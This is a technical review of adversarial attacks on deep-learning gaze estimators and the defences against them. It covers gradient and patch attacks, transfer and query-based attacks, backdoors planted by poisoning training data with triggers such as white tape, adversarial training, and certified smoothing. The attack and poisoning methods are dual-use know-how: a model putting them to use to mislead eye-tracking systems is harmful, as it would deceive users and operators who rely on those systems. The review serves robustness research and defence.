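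An unbounded search for the most extreme angle CA-Net can produce would test the output limit directly. Retraining CA-Net on a wider range of directions would be another test. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2020) released *ETH-XGaze*, a dataset of more than a million images of 110 people with extreme head poses and widely varying gaze, because earlier datasets covered too narrow a range of both. If a CA-Net trained on these images still stopped short of the 45° targets, the narrow laptop data could not be the reason.

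If the gradients turn out to be the problem, Athalye and colleagues describe an adapted attack. It runs the network normally to get the prediction, but computes the gradient with a smoother approximation of the part causing the problem. For CA-Net, the attacker could keep the real gates in the forward calculation and give them a gentler slope in the backward one.

Perturbations computed on another network would provide a further check. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats black-box attacks succeeding where white-box attacks fail as a strong sign of gradient masking. So if images altered to fool Full-Face shifted CA-Net's gaze estimates more than images altered using CA-Net's own gradients, the white-box result for CA-Net would be unreliable.

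Whoever runs these tests may have to rebuild CA-Net first, because Beihang University's *3D method* page lists the original code as "coming soon". Cheng and colleagues tested a version without the gates, and its error was only 0.32° higher. Attacking both versions would show whether the gates cause the plateau.

A limited output range would protect users less than one might expect from the 37° figure. To make a gaze keyboard select the wrong letter, an attacker only has to shift the estimated gaze to another point on the same screen, which is well inside the range that CA-Net normally covers.

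### Does a larger picture make the network easier to attack?

By the square-root rule for input size, Full-Face should need a bound about 17 times smaller than Gaze-Net for the same effect. Full-Face's gaze estimate comes within 2° of the target somewhere between ε = 2 and ε = 4, and Gaze-Net's does so between ε = 32 and ε = 64. The actual ratio is therefore between 8 and 32, which is consistent with the expected 17 but also with many other values.

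Based on its input size of 154,848 values, CA-Net should be about eight times as sensitive as Gaze-Net and half as sensitive as Full-Face. At ε = 1, predictions move about 3° for Gaze-Net, 10° for CA-Net and 26° for Full-Face. The order and the approximate gap between CA-Net and Full-Face are as expected, but CA-Net's predictions move only about three times as far as Gaze-Net's. RT-GENE, which takes two grey eye images of unstated size, moves about 18°. If those images are as small as Gaze-Net's, input size cannot be the main factor.

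The networks differ in too many other ways for a firm conclusion. Full-Face builds on the five convolutional layers of AlexNet, while Gaze-Net builds on the 13 of VGG-16. They were also trained with different losses, optimisers and learning rates. The most important difference may be how they handle head pose. Zhang and colleagues feed the head angles into Gaze-Net separately, after the convolutional layers, so an attack on the pixels cannot change them. Full-Face must infer head pose from the image, so an attacker may be able to change the apparent position of the head as well as the eyes.

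A controlled experiment would train one network design on the same faces at several resolutions and attack each trained network. It should include small pictures enlarged to full size, which have more pixels but no more detail. If the networks trained on enlarged pictures were as vulnerable as those trained on sharp large ones, the number of input pixels would matter more than the detail in them.

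### Are deeper networks harder to fool?

Feng's default attack in *Adversarial Attack and Training on Deep Learning-based Gaze estimation* raised the error to 78.7° on the LeNet-type network, which has two convolutional layers, but only to 34.9° on the AlexNet-type network, which has six. Feng concludes that greater capacity makes a network more resistant.

This comparison uses the same picture size and test person for both networks, so it has fewer confounders than the one between Full-Face and Gaze-Net, but it covers only two networks. The thesis gives their layer counts but not their numbers of weights, so the comparison is one of depth. In the results of Xu and colleagues, the order of vulnerability does not match the order of depth either. RT-GENE has the deepest backbone of their four networks, ResNet-18, and its predictions were the second easiest to steer at small bounds.

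Ten steps may also have been too few for the deeper network. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 iterations, as many as each attack needed to converge. Feng checked that the error levels off with more steps on the LeNet-type network but reports no such check for the AlexNet-type one. A longer search with several random starts could close part of the 44° gap. Even so, the attack raised the deeper network's error from 6.8° to 34.9°.

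## Can an attack work without the model's weights or the image file?

The attacks described so far require the network's weights and the ability to edit the pixels it receives. Few real attackers have both. An attacker who cannot edit the image has to change what the camera sees, for example with a printed sticker. If the weights are unavailable, the attacker can compute a perturbation on another network or work one out from the angles the estimator returns. An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the model before anyone uses it.

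Backdoors are the only attacks on gaze estimators with published results from a real camera. Adversarial patches have worked on stored photographs, and no published study appears to have tried to attack a gaze estimator without access to its weights.

### One patch for every picture

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their pixel noise would be difficult to reproduce physically, so they also tried an adversarial patch on Full-Face. The patch is a circle with a radius of 48 pixels, which covers about 3.6% of the 448 × 448 input. Its pattern and position are the same in every picture:

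$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x}\odot(1-\mathbf{m}) + \mathbf{p}\odot\mathbf{m}.$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is the patch, $\mathbf{m}$ is 1 inside the circle and 0 outside it, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attack applies the usual sign step to $\mathbf{p}$ with α = 1 and no bound ε. The circle avoids the facial landmarks so that software can still detect the face.

Xu and colleagues computed the patch from 10% of the test pictures, going through them five times. Each picture started from the pattern that had worked best on the one before. They then pasted the finished patch into all the test pictures and measured the error to the four usual targets, each about 60° from straight ahead. They repeated this with two weights of the smoothness penalty:

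| Weight of smoothness penalty | Mean error to the target | Standard deviation | Approximate movement towards the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1° | 5.1° | 50° |
| 1,000 | 18.0° | 9.8° | 42° |
| 5,000 | 38.4° | 17.5° | 22° |

Even the weakest result shows some control over the direction. If a sticker simply sent every prediction to the same place, the average error over the four targets would stay at about 60° or rise, because moving towards one target means moving away from others.

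Testing on some of the pictures used to compute the patch makes little difference, because even if the error on those pictures were zero, the other 90% would average only 11.3°. A more serious limit is that, under the paper's default settings, all the pictures show the same person. An attacker who wants to mislead a tracker about their own gaze can easily photograph themselves, but the experiment does not show that a patch computed on one face works on another.

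Xu and colleagues suggest printing the patch, sticking it to the face and taking new photographs, but they don't report testing this. They warn that the results might be disappointing because they used only one dataset and because printed colours differ from those on a screen. A printed patch would still require Full-Face's weights, since the attack computes the pattern from the network's gradients.

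### From paper to pixels

A printed pattern would have to remain effective despite several changes before it reaches the network. No published gaze experiment measures how much these changes weaken the pattern, so the figures here are rough calculations.

Printing and lighting reduce contrast. Black ink reflects some light, white paper is only as bright as the light falling on it, and a coloured lamp changes every colour. *BB-PATCH* (Kumar, Gupta and Buduru, 2024) describes an earlier patch attack on software that detects people. That attack penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce, but Xu and colleagues used no such penalty.

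A camera captures less of a patch's fine detail from farther away. The patch is 96 pixels wide in Full-Face's input, but it would be only about 21 pixels wide in a frame from a recording like RT-GENE's, where a face covers about 100 pixels. Enlarging the face crop cannot restore the lost detail. Smoother patterns should survive better, so the 18° and 38° results may be a better guide to how a printed patch would perform than the 10° result.

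The usual normalisation step limits the effect of head movement by keeping the face at roughly the same place and size in the crop, so a sticker on the cheek also stays in roughly the same place. However, a flat sticker that faces the camera narrows to 87% of its width when the head turns 30°, and on a curved cheek it also bends. In the digital experiment, the patch stayed a perfect circle however the person held their head.

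The sticker must also leave the face detectable. Xu and colleagues pasted theirs into images that had already been cropped after face detection, so their results do not show whether a detector would still find the face. If detection fails, the tracker produces no gaze direction, which may disrupt an application but gives the attacker no control over the direction.

Cropping and warping weaken fine noise the most. If the crop is half a pixel off, both across and down, from the one the attacker used, bilinear interpolation replaces each noise value with the average of four neighbours. When neighbouring signs are unrelated, only a quarter of the intended effect remains, and if the crop is off by a whole pixel, the noise works no better than random noise. Real gradients are probably more similar between neighbouring pixels, so the loss would be smaller, but landmark detectors are rarely accurate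 to a fraction of a pixel. A patch with broad shapes would lose much less.

Compression also removes faint noise, which matters to an attacker who edits a video stream before it reaches the estimator. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. In the standard brightness table at medium quality, the rounding steps range from 10 to 121. Random-looking noise of ±4 grey levels typically changes each strength by about 4, so rounding usually removes the noise where the original picture lacked that pattern, though it would remove far less of a high-contrast sticker.

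Many trackers also average their output over several frames to reduce jitter. If a sticker moved the prediction by 50° in 30% of frames and had no effect in the rest, a running mean would move by 15°, while a running median would hardly move. A sticker that worked in every frame would shift both.

Attackers can prepare for many of these changes with expectation over transformation, which Kumar and colleagues used for their own patches. Instead of fitting the patch to one exact position, the attack minimises the average error over many random variations:

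$$\min_{\mathbf{p}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x},T}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{G}(T(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{p})),\mathbf{t}\big)\Big],$$

where $T$ pastes the patch into picture $\mathbf{x}$ with a random rotation, size and position. One could add random lighting and blur. Xu and colleagues describe no such variation, so a patch designed for printing might survive better than theirs. It would probably also do worse on the original crops, because one pattern would have to work under many conditions.

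### Attacks on other cameras

Physical attacks have worked on other kinds of vision system. *Screen Perturbation* (Ye, Lan and colleagues, 2023) studied phones whose front camera sits beneath a small translucent part of the screen. A malicious app can light a few pixels above the lens, and the user is unlikely to notice the faint coloured blotches this adds to the photograph.

Lighting one pixel reduced the average accuracy of six image classifiers from 85% to 14%, and that of two face-recognition networks from 91% to 1.8%. Lighting several, less than 1% of the pixels above the camera, reduced accuracy to 5.5% and 0.25%, respectively. The evaluation used both simulated photographs and photographs from three commercial phones. The attacker needed a surrogate (a stand-in network trained for the same task) and an ordinary photograph of the person or object, but not the target network's weights.

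The results show that light added in front of a lens can mislead a network, but the networks tested do not estimate gaze, and a fall in accuracy does not show how precisely an attacker could control a continuous output. Blotches that make a face unrecognisable might move a gaze estimate by 5° or 50°, in an unpredictable direction.

Kumar and colleagues attacked networks whose task is closer to driver monitoring. These networks classify a driver's posture as safe or distracted from side-view images, without estimating gaze. A patch reduced the accuracy of ResNet50 from 97.6% to 51.2%, which is about chance level if the two classes are equally common. The accuracy of VGG16 fell less, from 98.1% to 75.3%. Kumar and colleagues describe a driver printing the patch and sticking it on the dashboard camera, but the reported tests use pictures from an existing dataset, so they do not show that a printed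 patch works either.

### Perturbations computed on another network

An attacker without the weights can train a surrogate network, compute the perturbation on it and hope that it also fools the target. This often works because perturbations transfer, so images altered to fool one network also fool another. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces* (2018) traces the discovery to Szegedy and colleagues, who found that classifiers with different designs and training data could share these weaknesses.

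There is much less evidence on regression models. Meng and colleagues attacked models that estimate drowsiness or reaction time from brain signals. They report that perturbations computed on a simple linear model also worked on a small neural network, and vice versa. Both models used the average signal power in two frequency bands, so the result may be weak evidence about deep networks that process faces.

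The results from Kumar and colleagues appear to show strong transfer, but the accuracy figures are oddly similar across networks. They computed a patch using ResNet50 and tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Accuracy fell to 34.21% on ResNet50, 34.22% on VGG16 and 34.21% on MobileNet, although the three networks differ in design and in their accuracy on unaltered pictures. Patches computed on the other two networks gave similarly close matches. Different networks would be very unlikely to agree this closely by chance, so the figures need an independent check.

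Transfer is harder between gaze networks that take different inputs. A perturbation for Full-Face covers a large colour picture of the face, while Gaze-Net receives a small greyscale picture of one eye. To work on Gaze-Net, the noise would have to survive cropping, shrinking and the loss of colour. Transfer between two full-face networks should be easier, but Xu and colleagues did not test their altered pictures on a second network. Feng's thesis, *Adversarial Attack and Training on Deep Learning-based Gaze estimation*, describes an attack that also uses the gradients of the network it targets.

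The nearest evidence comes from *PrivateGaze*, which hides a user's face from a gaze service. Du and colleagues trained it using a surrogate gaze network, and other estimators could still estimate gaze direction from the disguised images. Information written into an image using one gaze network can therefore be used by another.

However, the software is designed to preserve the true gaze direction, not to mislead an estimator. It also replaces the whole face, which a viewer would notice. It is therefore weak evidence that small perturbations would transfer. An attacker who can replace the whole picture could more easily submit an old photograph of the same person looking elsewhere.

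### Learning from the estimator's answers

An attacker can also submit slightly different images to the target network and compare its gaze estimates. In the three-pixel network used earlier, raising the first pixel by one level changes the yaw from 12° to 12.4°, a sensitivity of 0.4° per level. Testing each pixel this way gives all three sensitivities, and the attacker can then compute the perturbation as if the weights were known.

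For larger networks, attackers usually change many pixels at once in a random pattern $\mathbf{u}$ and estimate the gradient from the change in error:

$$\hat{\mathbf{g}} = \frac{\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{G}(\mathbf{x}+\mu\mathbf{u}),\mathbf{t})-\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{G}(\mathbf{x}),\mathbf{t})}{\mu}\,\mathbf{u},$$

where $\mu$ is the size of the test change. A single estimate is very noisy, but the average over many random patterns points roughly along the true gradient. Kumar and colleagues computed their patches with a method of this kind, which also carries information over from one step to the next.

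Gaze estimators suit this approach because they return continuous angles, which change a little with every slight change to the picture. A classifier that returns only a label may give the same label for thousands of slightly different pictures. The attacker does not need to know the true gaze direction, since the loss depends only on the returned angles and the chosen target.

The number of queries is the main obstacle. Full-Face takes 602,112 colour values, and testing them one at a time at 30 queries a second would take about 5.6 hours for a single gradient. The circular patch has only about 21,700 values, which would take 12 minutes. Testing random patterns can reduce the number of queries, but the gradient is less accurate.

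Small changes in the prediction may also disappear when a service rounds its angles. In the earlier example of a network with 602,112 equally influential values, random noise of 4 grey levels changed the prediction by only about 0.05°, and rounding to a tenth of a degree would often hide that. Changing pixels by more, or changing large blocks of them together, would give a clearer signal but a rougher estimate.

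An attacker could also train a surrogate on the target model's outputs, a method that Meng and colleagues describe but did not test. Du and colleagues list cloud-based gaze services such as RealEye and GazeRecorder, along with SeeSo and EyeWare, which run on the user's device. An attacker may be able to extract the weights from software installed on a device and then use a white-box attack.

### Backdoors

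To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a coloured square, to some training pictures and changes their gaze labels to a chosen direction. The trained network then outputs that direction whenever it detects the trigger. An attacker can poison a dataset that someone else will use for training, or distribute a trained model that contains the backdoor.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecureGaze*, tested this with a webcam and a piece of white tape. They added white squares to training pictures from GazeCapture, a large collection of smartphone photographs, and relabelled those pictures as looking straight ahead. Four participants then followed a red square as it appeared in each corner of a 24-inch monitor, once with tape on their faces and once without. The mean errors to the attacker's target were:

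| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With tape | 1.71° | 1.07° | 0.98° | 1.17° |
| Without tape | 17.1° | 18.9° | 11.2° | 9.77° |

With the tape on, the network predicted that people looking at the corners were looking almost straight ahead. The attack moved the predictions by only about 13° on average because the target was close to where people were looking. Digital triggers have caused larger errors. On ETH-XGaze, which includes a wider range of gaze directions, predictions for images with the trigger were on average 1.24° from the target and 44.5° from the true direction.

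The trigger makes the network represent different faces similarly. The last layer computes each gaze angle from a feature vector $\mathbf{h}$ and a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, as $\|\mathbf{w}\|\,\|\mathbf{h}\|\cos\alpha_h + b$, where $\alpha_h$ is the angle between the vectors and $b$ is a constant. Across four kinds of digital trigger, the variance of $\alpha_h$ on triggered pictures was 3% to 5% of its variance on ordinary ones. Every feature contributes to a gaze angle, so the trigger has to affect them all, whereas in a backdoored classifier a few features can decide the category.

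Du and colleagues describe their work as the first to show this threat to gaze estimation, but a TU Delft bachelor's thesis by Reda (2023) had already tested backdoor triggers on a gaze network.

For a thesis, Surdykowski used triggers that cover the whole picture. One was a pattern of regular waves, which Surdykowski tested in 21 runs with various wave spacings and strengths, poisoning 10% of the pictures. The backdoored networks had a mean error of 4.4° on clean pictures, compared with 3.86° for a network without a backdoor. Their predictions on triggered pictures were on average 0.22° from the attacker's target. Waves with an amplitude of one grey level were enough to bring every triggered prediction within 5° of the target.

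The second trigger was a soft, irregular pattern that resembles a change in lighting. At an amplitude of 5 levels, it brought only 24% of predictions within 5° of the target, which Surdykowski attributes to natural variation in lighting. The proportion rose to 93% at 20 levels and 99% at 50. All these tests were digital and used well-lit, normalised pictures. Surdykowski leaves tests with real cameras to future work.

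The tape experiment does not show that adversarial stickers would work. A backdoored network has learnt from many examples to respond to its trigger, so the attacker can choose one that cameras capture easily, such as plain white tape, which has no fine pattern to lose through printing, blur or compression. An adversarial patch has to exploit weaknesses left by ordinary training, and these may depend on details that a camera does not preserve.

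The tape also has little effect without the backdoor. After Du and colleagues retrained the network to remove the backdoor, predictions for people wearing the same tape were 7.6° to 16.6° from the attacker's target, close to the range without tape.

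## Which defences reduce the error, and at what cost?

Xu and colleagues tested only one defence on gaze estimators, adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked pictures. Feng also tested only this defence. It reduced the error under attack by about 10° for three of Xu and colleagues' networks and 33° for a fourth, and by 68° in Feng's study. The increase in error on unattacked pictures ranged from nothing measurable to about 7°. Researchers have developed defences with mathematical guarantees for other regression tasks, but these need thousands of network runs per picture.

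### Training on attacked pictures

Ordinary training looks for weights $\mathbf{w}$ that make the loss small on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it small on the worst picture an attacker could make from each of them:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\boldsymbol\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{G}_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{x}_i+\boldsymbol\delta_i),\,\mathbf{y}_i\big).$$

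The recorded gaze direction $\mathbf{y}_i$ stays the same because altering the pixels does not move the person's eyes. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so adversarial training approximates it with an iterative sign attack and trains the network on the resulting image. If that attack is weak, the network learns to resist only weak attacks. A ten-step attack also increases the number of gradient computations per weight update from one to eleven.

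Xu and colleagues used free adversarial training, a variant that needs less computation, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019. A single backward pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, so each one improves the network and advances the attack by one step. The software repeats this $m$ times on the same pictures and divides the number of passes through the dataset by $m$, so the total computation is about the same as for ordinary training.

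They combined this with a stability term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}(\mathcal{G}(\mathbf{x}),\mathbf{y}) + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}(\mathcal{G}(\mathbf{x}),\mathcal{G}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}})).$$

The first part is the usual training loss on the unaltered picture. The second part penalises any difference between the predictions for the unaltered and attacked pictures, and the weight $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ sets how much that difference counts.

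The small weights gave attacks little influence on the loss, especially for Full-Face. Full-Face used the absolute error with a weight of 0.01, so an attack that turned the prediction by 60° added only as much to the loss as 0.6° of ordinary error. Gaze-Net and RT-GENE used the squared error, which makes large shifts count for more. With weights of 0.05 and 0.005, the same 60° shift added as much as an ordinary error of 13° for Gaze-Net and 4° for RT-GENE.

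The attack used in training was also weaker than its bound of 64 grey levels, or 128 for Gaze-Net, suggests. Five steps of 0.25 levels can change a Full-Face pixel value by only 1.25 levels. Gaze-Net's steps covered 5 levels, and RT-GENE's single step covered at most 0.25. In the original free method, the perturbation carries over between batches and can grow larger, but most of it has then been computed on other pictures. Xu and colleagues do not say whether they reset it between batches.

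### Results for Full-Face, Gaze-Net and RT-GENE

Xu and colleagues attacked the defended networks with the usual four targets and steps of 0.125 levels. They left out CA-Net because it had already seemed robust.

| Network | Attacked error to the true direction, ε = 16, before → after defence | Error to the target after defence, ε = 64 | Unattacked error, before → after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
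| Full-Face | 60.6° → 50.7° | 3.3° | 2.5° → 2.7° |
| Gaze-Net | 34.5° → 24.8° | 20.3° | 4.6° → 3.9° |
| RT-GENE | 58.1° → 48.0° | 4.5° | 10.2° → 14.2° |
| RT-GENE, augmented | 57.7° → 24.5° | 28.0° | 10.9° → 15.5° |

The last column most likely gives the error on unaltered pictures. The paper's caption describes these figures as averages over all inputs and targets, which sounds like the result of an attack, but they are far too low to be errors under attack, measured against the true gaze direction.

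For Full-Face, the 10° improvement comes almost entirely from two of the four targets. The error relative to the true direction fell from about 69° to between 49° and 52° for the two more distant targets, but stayed close to 52° for the two nearer ones. The defence therefore stopped the prediction from turning much more than 50°, but had little effect on attacks with a target 50° away.

These averages understate one benefit, because the undefended Full-Face had already reached its targets long before ε = 16. A fairer comparison asks how much larger the attacker's bound has to be after the defence:

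| Network | Undefended: error to the target | Defended: similar error to the target | Increase in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Face | 11.2° at ε = 2 | 10.4° at ε = 16 | about 8 times |
| Gaze-Net | 26.9° at ε = 16 | 27.4° at ε = 32 | about 2 times |
| RT-GENE | 14.6° at ε = 4 | 14.3° at ε = 16 | about 4 times |
| RT-GENE, augmented | 27.7° at ε = 2 | 28.0° at ε = 64 | about 32 times |

By this measure, Full-Face improved more than Gaze-Net, although the attacked error fell by about 10° for both. The augmented RT-GENE improved by far the most. It trained for 64 passes through the data instead of 5, which may have given the stability term more time to take effect, but the augmentation could also have helped.

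The augmented network's ordinary error rose by 4.7°. Part of its gain against attacks may come from responding less to every change in the picture, including real eye movements. Gaze-Net's ordinary error fell by 0.7°, but this could be chance because there was only one test person.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not find the best settings for the defence. They also tested the defended networks only at bounds of 16 or more. An attacker who wants the changes to the image to be invisible would use a bound of about 4, and the defence might work much better at that bound.

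### Training only on attacked pictures

Feng replaced all 42,000 training images with attacked versions, made with ten steps of PGD at ε = 5. The test used the same attack on images of the held-out person.

| Network and training | Unattacked error | Error under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet type, ordinary | 8.8° | 78.7° |
| LeNet type, all pictures attacked | 8.8° | 10.8° |
| LeNet type, half the pictures attacked | 9.3° | 12.4° |
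| LeNet type, all attacked, 60 passes instead of 20 | 9.2° | 11.2° |
| LeNet type, Gaussian noise instead of an attack | 9.0° | 50.7° |
| AlexNet type, ordinary | 6.8° | 34.9° |
| AlexNet type, all pictures attacked | 13.9° | 13.5° |

For the small LeNet-type network, adversarial training does not appear to increase the error on new people, although it raised the error on the training people from 2.1° to 9.1°. The ordinary network had probably memorised details of those 14 faces that did not help with a fifteenth, so losing them did no harm. A network that is more accurate to begin with can lose more accuracy, as the AlexNet-type network did. The thesis reports no adversarial training for its most accurate network, the calibrated ResNet.

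AlexNet seems to have failed to learn, rather than to have been successfully defended. Its error on unattacked pictures equals the 13.9° of a constant guess on MPIIGaze, and its error on attacked pictures was slightly lower, though an attack should not reduce the error. A network that gives nearly the same answer for every picture would produce both results, because an attacker could barely change its output. Plotting the predictions would settle the matter, since they would all lie close together if the network had failed to learn.

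Feng also tested the PGD-trained LeNet-type network against six other gradient attacks, under which its errors ranged from 9.1° to 12.2°. All six attacks are closely related to PGD and used similar bounds. Neither study tested a defended gaze network against an adversarial patch.

### Why do the two studies differ so much?

| | Xu and colleagues | Feng |
|---|---|---|
| Role of attacked pictures in training | extra loss term with a weight of 0.005 to 0.05 | replace every ordinary picture |
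| Attack used in training | 1 or 5 steps of 0.125 to 1 level | 10 steps of 0.6 levels from a random start |
| Bound in the test | 16 to 64 | 5 |
| Steps in the test | 256 to 1,024 | 10 |
| Aim of the test attack | four targets about 60° away | any direction away from the truth |
| Network | Full-Face, Gaze-Net, RT-GENE | LeNet type and AlexNet type |

Feng's use of an untargeted attack cannot explain the better result in the thesis. At the same perturbation bound, an untargeted attack can cause at least as large an error as a targeted one, so it should have made Feng's figures worse.

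The test bound probably accounts for much of the gap. If the defence also makes Full-Face eight times less sensitive at small bounds, its prediction at ε = 5 would turn about as far as an undefended Full-Face prediction at ε = 0.6, or roughly 16°. That is still more than the LeNet-type network's, but far less than the 50° at ε = 16.

The training differed just as much. Feng's network trained only on attacked images, which the attack could alter up to the full bound used in the later test. Full-Face trained mainly on ordinary images, with a small penalty for attacks that may have changed each pixel value by only about one level.

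Feng's test was also easier to pass, since it used the same ten-step attack as the training. Athalye and colleagues showed with image classifiers that apparently strong defences can fail once the attacker adapts. Running the attack for 1,000 steps from several random starts, with targets in different directions, would show whether 10.8° is close to the true worst case. Testing the defended Full-Face at ε = 5 would also reduce the difference between the two tests.

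### Penalising instability without an attack

The stability regularisation of Nguyen and Raff, which penalises excessive changes in the prediction at random points near each training example, avoids the cost of an attack during training. Written out, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol\delta}\Big[\ell(\Delta_i)\cdot\mathbf{1}\big\{|\Delta_i|>|y_i-y_i^{(1)}|\big\}\Big],\qquad \Delta_i=f(\mathbf{x}_i)-f(\mathbf{x}_i+\boldsymbol\delta).$$

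Here $y_i^{(1)}$ is the nearest neighbour's label, and the possible size of the random change $\boldsymbol\delta$ depends on the distance to that neighbour. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

The neighbour rule might not suit gaze data. The picture with the most similar pixels will often show the same person in the same light, looking at another part of the screen. If the two labels differ by 10°, the penalty does not apply to changes in the prediction of up to 10°.

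Nguyen and Raff used only tabular data, so the closest evidence for gaze estimation is Feng's training on Gaussian noise. Like their method, it relies on random changes, but it has no stability penalty. The error under attack was 50.7° after Gaussian-noise training, compared with 10.8° after PGD training.

### Guarantees from averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing can guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size will succeed, whereas adversarial training can show only that particular attacks failed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee of this kind for image classifiers. The method adds different random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote among the predictions. A small perturbation hardly changes the mixture of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of the votes.

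In regression, the simplest replacement for the vote is the average prediction:

$$g(\mathbf{x})=\mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{e})],\qquad \mathbf{e}\sim\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0},\sigma^2\mathbf{I}),$$

where $f$ is the original network and σ the strength of the noise. As *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) points out, this requires no retraining.

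A classifier's guarantee can promise that the category will stay the same. A predicted angle nearly always changes by some tiny amount, so a guarantee for regression has to state a tolerance τ:

$$|g(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol\delta)-g(\mathbf{x})|\le\tau\quad\text{for every}\quad\|\boldsymbol\delta\|_2\le R.$$

$R$ is the certified radius, the size of the largest perturbation that the guarantee covers. Size is measured by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, rather than by the largest single change. The guarantee does not cover accuracy. A smoothed prediction that is 12° wrong on the original picture may still be 12° wrong, give or take τ, on an attacked one.

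Averaging predictions over noisy copies gives a weak guarantee when a few of the predictions are extreme, so Chiang, Kumar and colleagues used the median in *Detection as Regression* (2020). They prove that after a perturbation half as large as σ, the median lies between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original noisy predictions. If those percentiles are 4° apart, the median cannot move by more than 4°. They also remove most of the noise from each copy before passing it to the network, which brings the predictions closer together and strengthens the guarantee.

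Work since 2024 has concentrated on making such guarantees cover larger perturbations. *RS-Reg* (Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) lets the user choose both the tolerance and the probability with which an output must stay within it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized $\alpha$-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method that discards the most extreme predictions and averages the rest. The paper also proposes a benchmark for systems that estimate a camera's position from its images.

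Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, base the guarantee on how much the predictions vary under noise. If $C$ is their variance, the simplest version gives

$$R=\sigma\sqrt{\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\tau^2}{C}\right)}.$$

With a tolerance of 10°, the radius is 1.27σ if predictions typically vary by 5° and 0.47σ if they vary by 20°. A stronger version also uses the gradient of the smoothed prediction and the known range of possible outputs.

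Zhang and Frank tested the stronger version on two tasks, with 100 pictures for each. The first task was to estimate the rotation angle of handwritten digits. With a tolerance of 10°, the mean radius was 0.210, compared with 0.120 for the method that discards extreme predictions. The second was to estimate a person's age from a picture of their face. With a tolerance of 6 years, the mean radius was 2.15, compared with 0.82 for the other method. These radii are for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

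The guarantees hold with a chosen confidence, which was 90% in these comparisons. They rely on a statistical approximation that is accurate only with many noisy copies. In a separate check at 95% confidence, PGD broke the guarantee for 2 of 100 digits.

### Could a gaze estimator have a certificate?

None of these studies certifies a gaze estimator, and no such certificate has been found elsewhere. Pitch and yaw could each have their own guarantee, but the angle between two gaze directions is a more natural measure. The method in *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) should work with this angle, because it accepts any distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

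Applied to gaze, their method would run the network on many noisy copies of the image and choose the predicted direction with the smallest median angle to the others. Suppose the perturbation is half as large as σ and 69% of the noisy predictions lie within 3° of the chosen direction. The method would then guarantee that the attack cannot turn the chosen direction by more than 9°, apart from a small allowance for sampling error.

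The number of pixels decides whether such a guarantee would cover the attacks described earlier. On the scale from 0 to 1, changing all $n$ pixel values by ε grey levels produces an L2 size of

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{255}\sqrt{n}.$$

For ε = 4, this is 0.73 for Gaze-Net's small eye picture and 12.2 for Full-Face. The face-age radius of 2.15 would cover the first but not the second. Full-Face's disadvantage could be smaller in practice, because large pictures may tolerate stronger noise when a network can average over more pixels. A visible patch would usually lie far outside either radius. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) certifies directly against L∞ perturbations, including on face pictures, but only for classification.

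Accuracy would be a problem even for Gaze-Net. In the face-age test, the mean radius was 0.62 with noise of σ = 0.25 and 1.52 with σ = 0.5. If gaze behaved similarly, a radius of 0.73 would need noise of at least 64 grey levels, nearly as strong as the assumed contrast of 80 levels between the iris and the white of the eye. The age estimates also became less accurate as the noise increased, and an eye image has far fewer pixels than a face image for recovering the signal.

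The other obstacle is that randomized smoothing is slow. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the long running time the method's main weakness. Each digit certificate from Zhang and Frank took 10,000 network runs and about 5 to 10 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, and a webcam delivers 150 to 300 frames in that time. A developer could certify a sample of stored pictures before release, but not every live frame.

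### Checks around the network

A tracker can also filter its input or compare the prediction with other information. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Feng proposes or tests such checks, so the estimates here are based only on how their attacks behaved. The defence in *SecureGaze*, by Du and colleagues, does not help here because it looks for the trigger of a planted backdoor.

The simplest check is to reject implausible gaze directions. A tracker that only has to follow someone's gaze on a laptop screen could discard any prediction well off the screen. This would catch the 2021 attacks when they succeed, but not an attack that moves the prediction from one part of the screen to another.

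Input filtering, such as blurring or compressing each picture, should remove much of the fine noise from an attack designed without the filter in mind. An attacker who knows the filter can include it in the gradient calculation, or use the smoothness penalty to produce noise that survives blurring. The system could instead compare the predictions with and without the filter and reject the frame if they differ by several degrees. An attacker who knows about this check would minimise the sum of the two errors, as Xu and colleagues did for CA-Net's two outputs.

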